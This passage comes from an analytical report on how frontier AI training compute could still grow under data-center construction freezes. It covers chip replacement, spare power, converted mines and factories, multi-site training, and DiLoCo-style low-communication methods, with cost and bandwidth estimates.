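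The formula depends on growth rates that have changed since 2022. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a maximum worthwhile run length of 3.6 years from hardware progress alone, 1.2 years with software progress included, and 6.5 months with spending growth as well. Their software estimate came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Compute requirements have fallen faster for language models, which makes long runs less attractive.

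The limit also depends on whether a developer can add chips during a run. If it can, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait, since the new money can go into the current run. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis, with the training method fixed at the start, and found a limit of 10.2 months at the 2022 rates. The same equation gives about 6 months at the rates Parshall uses. Developers can also adopt some new methods during a run, which makes starting early less of a disadvantage than the formula implies.

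Developers do not seem to plan this way, however. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program at Epoch AI, compared the formula with data on past training runs. On average, the runs used GPUs released two and a half years earlier, which suggests that nobody was timing them to get the newest hardware. People at EleutherAI, an open research group, said that new chips arrive in jumps that are too unpredictable to plan around. The paper also points out that chips keep their value after a run ends, while the formula counts their whole cost as part of that run. It still found the limits plausible, because the longest run in its data took six months and exceeded only the limit of 5.4 months from the strictest version of the formula.

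So the formula is a poor description of how developers make decisions, but it gives a reasonable idea of when a run has gone on too long. If runs keep getting longer at the recent rate, Epoch AI expects them to reach that limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. A freeze would probably make this happen sooner. Equipment failures also make long runs harder, especially on larger clusters, which have more parts that can break. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, staff had to find and fix a failure at least every day or two. Companies have since trained on far larger clusters for months, so failures make long runs slower and more expensive but do not rule them out.

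### Replacing chips within the same power supply

Reassigning chips and extending runs both use a fixed amount of computing capacity. Replacing old chips with more efficient ones adds capacity at a site without increasing its power supply. The table compares the power different systems need per H100-equivalent, based on rated server power from Parshall and the figure for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). None of the numbers include power for cooling the building.

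| System | Power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s, air-cooled | 10.2 kW | 8 | 1.28 |
| Server with 8 B200s (Blackwell), air-cooled | 14.3 kW | about 18 | 0.79 |
| Server with 4 Grace Blackwell GPUs, liquid-cooled | just over 6 kW | about 9 | 0.66 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 MW | 1.5 million | 0.63 |

Replacing H100s with liquid-cooled Blackwell systems would nearly double a site's computing capacity. A site with just enough power for the reference run on H100s could then do about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 100 days. New Carlisle could gain almost as much. It has 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than any other site that Epoch AI tracks, but only about 820,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. With hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, it could hold 1.6 million. These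 site estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power figures to be off by a factor of more than 1.4.

Most of the world's capacity is already too new to offer such a gain. Chips sold before 2025 made up only about a third of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, and they make up about a sixth of what is running now. If those older chips were all as inefficient as H100s, replacing them with Blackwell systems would increase the world's capacity by about 15%. By January 2026, Nvidia was making most of its AI revenue from the B300, a later Blackwell chip, and less than a tenth from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

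Larger gains would have to come from future chips, such as Rubin, Nvidia's announced successor to Blackwell. EPRI assumes that energy efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year for the rest of the decade, partly because training is moving to numbers with fewer bits. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI has measured for leading chips, a site with a fixed power supply could double its computing capacity in two years and multiply it by more than five in five years, if the owner replaced all the hardware each time. Replacement alone would let frontier training compute keep growing, but it would take four or five years to grow as much as it now does in about one.

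#### Cooling, racks and floors

Some halls can't house the most efficient systems without new cooling and wiring. Fans and air conditioning can cool a rack of four H100 servers, which draws about 41 kilowatts. Nvidia's standard Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and draws at least 110 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling. The owner has to install liquid cooling at every rack, which requires pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and usually new equipment outside the building. The cables and switchgear that feed each rack also have to carry more than twice as much power as before, even if the site's total power use doesn't rise.

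Weight can be a problem too. A rack of this kind weighs about 1.4 metric tons and stands on roughly two-thirds of a square meter, so the floor has to bear about two tons per square meter. Many older data centers have raised floors, with cables and cold air running underneath, and some of these can't bear that load. An owner can reinforce the floor or put the racks on the concrete slab below. Space is rarely a problem, because the racks would use up the site's power long before they filled the hall.

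Air-cooled Blackwell servers avoid most of these problems and are often the easier upgrade for an older hall, since they require little or no building work. They need 38% less power per H100-equivalent than H100 servers, which gives about 60% more computing capacity for the same power, compared with 94% more for the liquid-cooled version. The owner may have to spread the servers over more racks because each server draws 14 kilowatts instead of 10.

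#### Cost and supply of new chips

Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a new campus, so refitting a site of 350 to 475 megawatts would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion, plus any work on cooling. The owner also loses the use of each hall during the work. When chips are scarce, removing working ones makes sense mainly where power is even scarcer. The removed chips could be useful at another site with power to spare.

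Chips are hard to get now, but a broad freeze on construction would make them easier to get. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at this rate they would sell more than 30 million in 2026. Nearly all of these chips go into new capacity. Under a broad freeze, replacing every chip sold before 2025 would use only about 13 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the projected 2026 output. Chips would get cheaper, and power and space in existing buildings would get more expensive. A freeze in just one state or country would affect supply much less, because the chips would go elsewhere.

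The federal bill would probably bar such replacements, but the state limits mostly would not.

### Using spare power

Many data centers reserve more power than their chips use. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but Parshall cites a test in which one peaked at 8.48 kilowatts during training. An operator who had reserved the full rating for each server could run about 20% more servers on the same power. This carries some risk because the chips in a synchronous run tend to reach peak power together. Software limits on each chip's power can prevent an overload, but they slow the chips somewhat.

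Better cooling also frees up power. Epoch AI assumes that data centers run by companies such as Google and Amazon have a peak power demand about 1.2 times that of their computing equipment, compared with 1.4 times elsewhere. A site that cut this ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17% more chips on the same power connection, but it would usually need new cooling equipment and therefore some construction.

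#### Pausing when the grid is busiest

The electricity grid has far more spare power than any data center does. Utilities build power plants and lines to meet demand in the few busiest hours of the year, such as hot summer afternoons, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A data center that agreed to use less power during those hours could connect without requiring new power plants.

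*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand US grids could absorb this way. The study added a constant new load to hourly records of electricity use for regions that cover most of the country, then reduced that load whenever total demand would have exceeded its past peak. The grids could take on 76 gigawatts if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. Even 76 gigawatts is enough for at least 160 reference runs at once. But the study compared total demand with total generating capacity and did not check whether local power lines could deliver the electricity to any given site.

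Training is easier to pause than most uses of a data center because the software regularly saves the model's state, so an operator can stop a run and resume it later. Pausing 1% of the time would lengthen the reference run by about a day. Inference is less flexible because customers are waiting for answers, though an operator can sometimes send their requests to another region. EPRI advises grid planners to account for flexible training and inference, and for on-site generators and batteries.

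Early trials have been small. In Phoenix in May 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while the local grid was under strain. The reference run uses more than a thousand times as many chips. Emerald's software slowed or paused only jobs that could wait. Google went further in August 2025, agreeing with two US utilities to reduce machine learning work at some of its data centers when electricity demand is high. Neither case shows how repeated interruptions would affect a frontier run, though stopping for a few hours should be no harder than recovering from an equipment failure.

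Most of the capacity in the Duke estimate would be of little use under a construction freeze, because it is grid capacity for new data centers, which nobody could build. An existing site could benefit if its utility let it draw more power outside peak hours, but it would also need enough space, transformer capacity and cooling for the extra chips. In New York and Texas, the current pauses on permits and grid approvals could also delay the increase in power.

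### Converting mines and factories

Cryptocurrency mines already have large grid connections, which are what AI developers find hardest to get. Bitcoin miners run specialized chips around the clock to compete for new coins. Figures in Epoch AI's article on decentralized training imply that the whole Bitcoin network would draw about 14 gigawatts even if all its machines were as efficient as those of IREN, a large mining company. That is enough power for 30 to 40 reference runs at once, though the mines are spread across many countries and most are small.

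Mining chips can't be used for training, so a developer converting a cryptocurrency mine keeps the land and the power connection and rebuilds most of the rest. A mine can be a simple shed with fans because it loses little when a machine overheats or the power fails. A training run needs liquid cooling, backup power and a fast network between the chips. IREN puts the cost of a mine's infrastructure at $750,000 per megawatt. Land, buildings and power equipment for a new AI campus cost about $14 million per megawatt, assuming they make up a third of the campus's total cost.

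Several companies have done this on a large scale. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates and projections for four AI sites on the grounds of Bitcoin mines.

| Site | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Marble, North Carolina | not estimated | 79,000 |
| Helios, Texas | 0 | 160,000 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 20,000 | 270,000 |

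Together, the four would have 759,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two and a half reference runs but only about 2% of the world's stock. None is large enough for the reference run on its own yet, though Lake Mariner is close and should reach 470,000 H100-equivalents by March 2027.

A factory is a large, solid building, often with good road access and some power. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, put Colossus 1 into a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running there after 122 days. A new data center of that size usually takes years. Colossus 1 now has about 280,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the reference run in 105 days, so one converted factory can be enough for a frontier training run.

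Power was harder to get than the building. EPRI reports that xAI's first 100,000 GPUs drew about 150 megawatts, 5% of the local utility's peak demand. When xAI doubled the number of GPUs, it had to rely on gas generators while it waited for the grid to supply 300 megawatts. Under a freeze, a company might be able to buy and refit a factory, but it would often need a new permit or grid approval for the power.

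All these conversions involve construction, even when the outside walls stay in place. The ways of using spare power and old buildings differ considerably in how much work they need and how likely a freeze is to stop it.

| Method | Physical work | Is it construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding servers within a site's existing power and cooling | Racks and cables in a finished hall | Hardly |
| Improving a site's cooling | New pumps, chillers or pipes | Some |
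| Drawing more power outside peak hours | Often transformers, cooling and more hall space | Usually some |
| Converting a cryptocurrency mine | New or rebuilt halls, liquid cooling, backup power | Yes, but the grid connection stays |
| Converting a factory or warehouse | Cooling, power equipment and usually a larger grid connection | Yes, but the shell stays |

Under the federal bill, a converted mine or factory would count as an AI data center regardless of the building's age. The state freezes restrict mines less, because a mine that already has its grid connection and environmental permits may need few new approvals. But Governor Hochul's order could still stop Lake Mariner from expanding further if the expansion requires a new state permit of the kind the order pauses.

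## Linking large data centers with fast fiber

Distributed training spreads one run over distant sites under a single coordinator. A developer with chips at several sites can train this way if the network between the sites is fast enough. In the most direct form, synchronous training, all sites combine their updates at every step. Low-communication training needs much less bandwidth but changes the training procedure.

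### One step across several sites

Some of the traffic in a training run can't travel far, because chips that share one copy of a model often have to wait for each other's results. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber, so a thousand exchanges over that distance would add at least 5 seconds to every step. Engineers therefore usually keep at least one full copy of the model at each site and send only gradients between sites. A step then has four stages:

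1. Each site gets a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity, so that all sites finish at about the same time.
2. The chips at each site compute their gradients and add them up over the site's internal network. Each chip ends up with the site's total for a small slice of the parameters.
3. Each chip exchanges its slice with its counterparts at the other sites, which gives the total for the whole batch.
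4. The chips at each site share the combined slices with one another, and every copy of the model makes the same change.

Adding the gradients together within each site before sending them keeps most of the traffic off the long-distance link. A site with 10,000 chips sends one combined gradient instead of thousands of separate ones. Apart from small rounding differences, the model is the same as if all the chips had been in one building.

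The next step can't start until the combined gradient arrives, so the whole run can go only as fast as its slowest site or link. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, explains that one slow part leaves all the other GPUs idle.

### Bandwidth and delay

The bandwidth a link needs depends on the size of the model and the length of a step:

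bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds per step

For a model with one trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each site has to send 16 terabits per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is 1.6 terabits per second in each direction.

This figure is a minimum because it assumes the link is busy during the entire step. Gradients become available only during the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the computing time. Sending them all in that window would require 2.4 terabits per second. If the sites waited until they had finished computing to exchange gradients, and the exchange could lengthen the step by only 5%, the link would need about 32 terabits per second.

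Even that would fit on one pair of optical fibers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that a pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second in total, and that a standard cable contains 144 pairs. The table shows how long various links would take to send the 16 terabits.

| Link | Capacity per second | Time to send 16 terabits | Signal delay over 1,000 km |
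|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet line | 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 5 milliseconds |
| Two channels on one fiber pair | 1.6 terabits | 10 seconds | 5 milliseconds |
| One full fiber pair | 51.2 terabits | 0.3 seconds | 5 milliseconds |
| About 120 fiber pairs | 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) | 3 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |

To combine their gradients, two sites must send data across the link at least twice, once to deliver the parts that the other site will add up and once to return the totals. At a distance of 1,000 kilometers, the two crossings add 10 milliseconds of delay, or 0.1% of a 10-second step. This delay matters more than bandwidth only if the link carries over 1.6 petabits per second, a thousand times the required minimum. For sites on opposite sides of the Earth, the two crossings would take about 200 milliseconds, or 2% of the step.

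Larger models need more bandwidth, and the sites have to exchange gradients for all parameters, not just the active ones. Epoch AI assumes 18 times as many total as active parameters, a ratio based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At that ratio, a model with 2 trillion active parameters would have 36 trillion in total. If each training step took 10 seconds, it would need at least 58 terabits per second, which two fiber pairs could carry.

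Adding sites doesn't require faster links if the sites form a ring and pass partial sums around it in both directions. Each link then carries slightly less than one full gradient each way, regardless of the number of sites. A developer that split the reference run among 18 to 25 sites of 20 megawatts each to stay below a size threshold could therefore train one model on all of them. Each site would have room for at least 12,000 H100s, enough to hold a full copy of the model. The developer would still have to build any sites it didn't already have.

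### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's 2025 article contains the most detailed public design for a very large distributed run. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber connects 23 data centers in the eastern United States. The data centers are near gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A single company would control the whole run, although the article's title uses the word "decentralized".

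| Part of the design | Epoch AI's assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 51,000 Grace Blackwell racks with 3.7 million GPUs |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |
| Steps | 1.8 million, about 4.8 seconds each |
| Links between neighboring sites | 6 petabits per second in each direction |
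| Time to combine gradients | About 220 milliseconds per step |

The run would use fifty times the training compute of the reference run. Sending the gradients would take 190 milliseconds of each step, and the signal's trip around the ring would take another 24. Combining the gradients would lengthen the run by less than 5%, even if computing stopped during the exchange. If the exchange could continue throughout the step, links of about 240 terabits per second would be enough.

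The network would be cheap for a project of this size. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber, almost all of it for laying the cable underground, and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the data centers' $90 billion construction cost, which doesn't include another $150 billion for racks. But Epoch AI's cost breakdown doesn't list optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second each. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion, or about 4% of the construction cost.

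Batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI extrapolates its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs, while DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, the run would need about 32 million steps, and each step would have to take less than 0.3 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Adding a 220-millisecond exchange to each step would nearly double the length of the run unless the exchange overlapped with computing. Faster links could help, but the 24 milliseconds of delay would remain.

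The design shows that distance between data centers is not a major obstacle to a training run far larger than any today. But it depends on 23 new data centers of about 300 megawatts or more each, so a freeze on construction would block it.

### Nvidia's two-site test

Nvidia tested synchronous training over a long distance with Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one data center in Chicago. It then moved half of the work to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away, but kept the total number of GPUs the same, so any loss of speed would come from splitting the run.

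A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the theoretical minimum for that distance. Real cables seldom follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so the two sites together trained at 96% of the speed of a single site with the same total computing power. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about four days longer.

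The software combined gradients in stages, as described above. It also split them into chunks and sent finished chunks while the GPUs were still computing the rest, which hid most of the communication time.

Nvidia sells the GPUs and network equipment for such systems, so it has an interest in a good result. It didn't publish the bandwidth of the link, which makes the test hard to compare with other networks. The number of GPUs in the test was only about 1% of the number of H100s the reference run needs. A larger run would have more failures and probably shorter steps, but the traffic between the sites would depend on the size of the model, not the number of GPUs.

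### What companies have disclosed

Google has trained leading models this way since at least 2023. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra synchronously in multiple data centers on TPUs, Google's own chips. Google split each copy of the model among chips within one SuperPod, a group of up to 4,096 TPUs, and divided the data among the SuperPods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training a later generation on several groups of 8,960 newer TPUs, again in multiple data centers. Each group had the peak speed of about 4,200 H100s.

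Google has not said how far apart those data centers were. Epoch AI suspects that the groups used for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus. Google's newer network is designed for much larger systems. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster, though these figures are the network's limits and not the size of a completed run.

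OpenAI turned to multi-site training for GPT-4.5 because the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*. The company apparently went back to a single site for GPT-6 Astra, once Abilene was large enough.

Microsoft has disclosed the longest link between sites of any of these companies. In November 2025, it announced a link between its new Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Light would take about 6 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber. Microsoft says it chose distant locations because of the land and power available there. OpenAI is among the intended users, but Microsoft's announcement does not name any model that either company had trained across both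 sites.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also reaches earlier generations of AI supercomputers. To build it, the company added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, some of it newly laid and some bought years earlier for other uses. Such figures usually count each fiber in a cable separately, so the routes are much shorter. Microsoft still packs chips as tightly as it can within each site, and built the Atlanta data center with two floors to shorten the cables.

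#### Meta's Prometheus

Meta has joined existing buildings into one large cluster. Converge Digest reports that it emptied five neighboring data centers, moved their work elsewhere, dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled the network capacity. The resulting cluster of 129,000 H100s could finish the reference run in about 230 days. Techstrong.it reports that the project took only months. But the buildings were next to each other, and Meta had room elsewhere for their old work.

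Meta's current project, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio, where the company ran web traffic two years ago. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one machine across multiple buildings. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, and plans to expand to about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the cluster had 536,000 H100-equivalents in early October 2026, nearly twice what the reference run needs. Some of this capacity came from weatherproof tents and new AI data centers rather than old buildings.

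The connections between the buildings are far faster than gradient exchange requires. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, Meta's term for groups of data centers. At 16 petabits per second, sending the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take a millisecond. The extra capacity leaves room for larger models, shorter steps and other traffic. But the links within a group of chips have about 4.5 times the capacity of the links out of it, so the software still has to keep most traffic local.

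Longer cables also require switches with more memory. As a receiving switch fills up, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the pause takes effect. On a 100-kilometer link running at 800 gigabits per second, that amounts to about 100 megabytes, which the switch must store or lose. Meta uses switches with large buffers on its longer links for this reason. For even longer distances, it has built regional backbone networks, according to Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*.

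Hardware failures may be a bigger problem than distance. Lee and colleagues report that training runs for Muse Wonder were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, and that later fixes lengthened the interval to more than 54,000. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour, and a run on a million about every three minutes. Meta still kept its goodput, the share of the run spent on useful training, above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning. To do as well with a million GPUs, it would need to make failures rarer or recover from them much faster. A single-site run of the same size would have nearly the same problem, though long-distance links add more parts that can fail.

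### Pooling Europe's chips

Distributed training could help most where a region has many chips but no site large enough for a frontier run. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, concludes that distributed training could combine chips that are now in clusters too small for frontier work, but can't make up for Europe's shortage of chips.

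They estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both counts must leave out a lot of capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone could use more than 1.4 million at the time. The ratio of about eleven to one is probably more informative than the totals. If Europe had only 123,000, the reference run would take about 240 days on all of them, assuming the same utilization and no loss from splitting the run. That is just within 8.5 months, the longest worthwhile length for a run when spending doesn't grow, but it would leave no chips for anything else.

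The study also projects that Europe could have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States. Most of that growth depends on data centers that don't exist yet, so a European construction freeze would prevent much of it. Without a freeze, distributed training would make the expansion easier. Power companies are more willing to supply several small sites than one huge one, and developers could apply for connections in several countries at once. Governments may also find it easier to agree on a project that brings data centers to more than one country.

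### Existing sites and new campuses

Developers keep building enormous campuses even though training can be distributed across sites. Meta (2026) plans to expand Hyperion, an 11-building campus in Louisiana, to as much as 5 gigawatts, enough power for at least ten reference runs at once. Epoch AI gives several reasons for preferring a single campus. Using several sites requires getting more permits, following more local rules and finding skilled workers in more places. Long-distance links can fail, and saving and restarting a run is more complicated when its chips are far apart. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than long-distance links can handle.

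Developers choose several sites when one location can't supply enough power. Epoch AI notes that US grid requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and that utilities worry about investing to serve one huge customer that might later leave. It expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can, and to link several sites for runs above 10 gigawatts. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies already working on networks that connect data centers across regions.

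These are mostly reasons to spread new construction over several places. Under a freeze, developers could not build a larger campus and could link only the sites they already had. Linking would let one training run use more chips than the largest site holds, but it would not add computing capacity. The developer would still need many of its chips for customers and experiments.

Existing sites are also harder to combine than identical new ones. They often have different generations of chips, so the software has to give faster sites more work. Chips from different makers may also need different software. A developer that rents chips from several cloud companies would need all of them to cooperate on the network. Some sites are far from any cable with spare fibers.

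The last problem is the easiest to solve with money. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 kilometers of new cable would cost about $60 million, or 5% of the reference run's $1.2 billion cost at 2025 cloud rates. Switches and transceivers would add to this, but a link of a few dozen terabits per second needs relatively few of them. Current state and local limits mostly restrict data centers, not the cables between them, although a new cable route needs its own permits. The federal bill could be stricter, because a court might rule that installing new network equipment at an existing AI data center counts as upgrading it.

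## Training across sites that exchange updates rarely

If distant sites each trained alone for a hundred steps between exchanges, instead of combining gradients at every step, the links between them would carry about a hundred times less data. Many data centers already have connections that could handle the reduced traffic. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model can end up worse than one trained with the same computing power at a single site.

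### How DiLoCo works

Most recent low-communication training builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, describe a loop that runs until the end of training:

1. Every site gets a copy of the current model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data. It usually uses AdamW, a standard optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes).
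3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round and sends off these changes.
4. The sites, or a coordinator, average the changes.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average to the model from the start of the round. The result is the starting model for the next round.

Let θ stand for the parameters at the start of a round and θ_m for the parameters at site m after its H steps. With M sites, the change from each site and the average change are

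Δ_m = θ − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

The simplest outer update is θ − Δ, which gives the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past changes:

v ← μ × v + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

The number μ, often 0.9, sets how much of the old total carries over, and η, often 0.7, sets the size of the update. If a parameter moves the same way round after round, v builds up and the parameter moves faster in that direction, while movements that keep reversing cancel out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces much better models than plain averaging.

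The basic idea dates back to at least 1993. In local SGD, several machines run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic training algorithm, on their own data and average their parameters from time to time. If every machine takes just one SGD step before averaging, this is the same as synchronous training. In 2017 a Google team used local SGD for federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Later work on federated learning added the outer optimizer, and DiLoCo adapted the combination to language models.

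### Bandwidth with rare exchanges

The trillion-parameter model in the synchronous example needed 1.6 terabits per second for 10-second steps. With H = 100, the sites exchange changes every 1,000 seconds instead. They can also round each number from the usual 16 bits to 4 before sending it.

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
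| Synchronous, 16 bits | 16 terabits | 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16 bits | 16 terabits | 1,000 seconds | 16 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 4 terabits | 1,000 seconds | 4 gigabits per second |
| The same with 36 trillion parameters | 144 terabits | 1,000 seconds | 144 gigabits per second |

A business internet line of 10 gigabits per second could carry the 4 gigabits. The model in the last row, with 2 trillion active parameters and 36 trillion in total, would need less than a fifth of one 800-gigabit channel on a fiber pair. Each site still has to be large enough to hold and train a full copy of the model.

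Rare exchanges also make short steps less of a problem. With small batches, exchanging updates at every step would nearly double the length of Epoch AI's 23-site run, while exchanging them every 100 steps would lengthen it by less than 1%.

These averages understate the bandwidth that the original version of DiLoCo needs, because its traffic comes in bursts and the sites stop training while they exchange changes. Sending 4 terabits over a link of 4 gigabits per second takes 1,000 seconds. The training between exchanges also takes 1,000 seconds, so the run would take at least twice as long as it would without the waits. Keeping the wait to 5% of the training time would require at least 80 gigabits per second.

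Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues introduced in 2025, spreads out the traffic by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. If the trillion-parameter model were divided into 100 equal fragments, each site could send one 40-gigabit fragment per step, which would take the full 10 seconds of the step on a 4-gigabit-per-second link. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Douillard and colleagues report that a short delay makes little difference to the model's quality.

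The interval between exchanges can also vary during training. In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that sites can work alone for longer late in training, when each step changes the model less. Their software measures how much the copies of the model have changed and how closely those changes agree, and lengthens or shortens the interval accordingly. It also adjusts the outer optimizer, since a longer interval produces larger changes. The method needed 27% fewer exchanges than DiLoCo with a fixed interval and reached a slightly lower average training loss (a measure of prediction error). The pretraining tests used a model with only 215 million parameters.

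*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* relaxes the requirement that all copies match after every exchange. The sites mix their models approximately, partly while training continues. A delayed or failed connection therefore does less damage, but the copies match less closely.

### Compressing the updates

Rounding to 4 bits is one of several ways to shrink an update. Other ways that He and colleagues list are sending only selected entries and sending a simplified version of the whole update. All of these methods lose information, and the losses can add up if the same small changes disappear in every round.

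Error feedback prevents this by saving whatever the compression left out and adding it to the next update. If C is the compression and e is the saved remainder, each site does the following:

sent = C(Δ_m + e)

e ← Δ_m + e − sent

Suppose the compression rounds to whole numbers and a parameter changes by 0.4 in every round. With plain rounding, the site would send 0 each time, and the change would never reach the other sites. With error feedback, it sends 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 over five rounds, which adds up to the correct total of 2. Error feedback takes extra memory because each site has to store a remainder for every parameter.

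Simple rounding seems to work down to about 4 bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters while simulating frequent hardware failures. Rounding the exchanged updates to 4 bits gave about the same benchmark scores as 16 bits, but rounding to 2 bits or 1 bit made the model unacceptably worse.

### What a long fiber link has to deliver

Long-distance fiber links are built to work without errors 99.999% of the time, which allows about 86 seconds of downtime in a 100-day run. *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs* (Reddy, 2026) examines whether DiLoCo needs such reliable links. It simulates four sites that send their updates to a central hub over fiber, and compares each trained model with one trained over a perfect link.

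Most of the measurements come from a tiny neural network with 22,000 parameters. With 5 bits per number, its final loss was 0.4% higher than over a perfect link, which could be chance. The penalty was 1.8% with 4 bits and 5.2% with 3 bits. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, which would be two days of downtime in a 100-day run, the penalty was too small to distinguish from zero. Missing 10% raised the loss by about 2.4%.

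Errors in some bits do more damage than errors in others. Reddy groups the numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale, which sets their size. An error in one number adds a little noise, but an error in the scale can make all 32 numbers wildly wrong. In a test with a 70-million-parameter language model, one error per million scale bits was enough to ruin training. The network therefore has to detect damaged scales and discard the data.

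Rounding can also harm training over time if the hub and the sites apply different versions of an update. In one test, the hub applied the exact update to its own model but sent the sites a version rounded to 4 bits. After 640 rounds, the loss was 86% higher than with a perfect link. When the hub applied the rounded version too, the penalty disappeared. This fits the good results with 4-bit updates in larger language models.

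In the simulation, a single channel over 1,000 kilometers of fiber could carry 158 billion numbers per second at 5 bits per number. At that rate, sending the changes for a trillion-parameter model would take a little over six of the 1,000 seconds between exchanges. Loosening the reliability standard to what training can tolerate would add only 6% to the channel's capacity, so developers have little reason to build special links for training.

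The simulation does not show how precise the updates must be late in a language model's training. The 70-million-parameter model did well with 1 bit per number, but only during the first 340 rounds, before most of its learning. The 1-bit format failed on the tiny network, which Reddy trained to completion.

### Failures, slow chips and spare capacity

DiLoCo and its streaming version make every site wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. A coordinator running on ordinary processors keeps the main copy of the model and collects fragments from the sites in the background. It can proceed once a minimum number of sites, possibly just one, have reported, though it usually waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange. If a site fails, the others continue, and when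 it recovers it can copy the current state from one of them.

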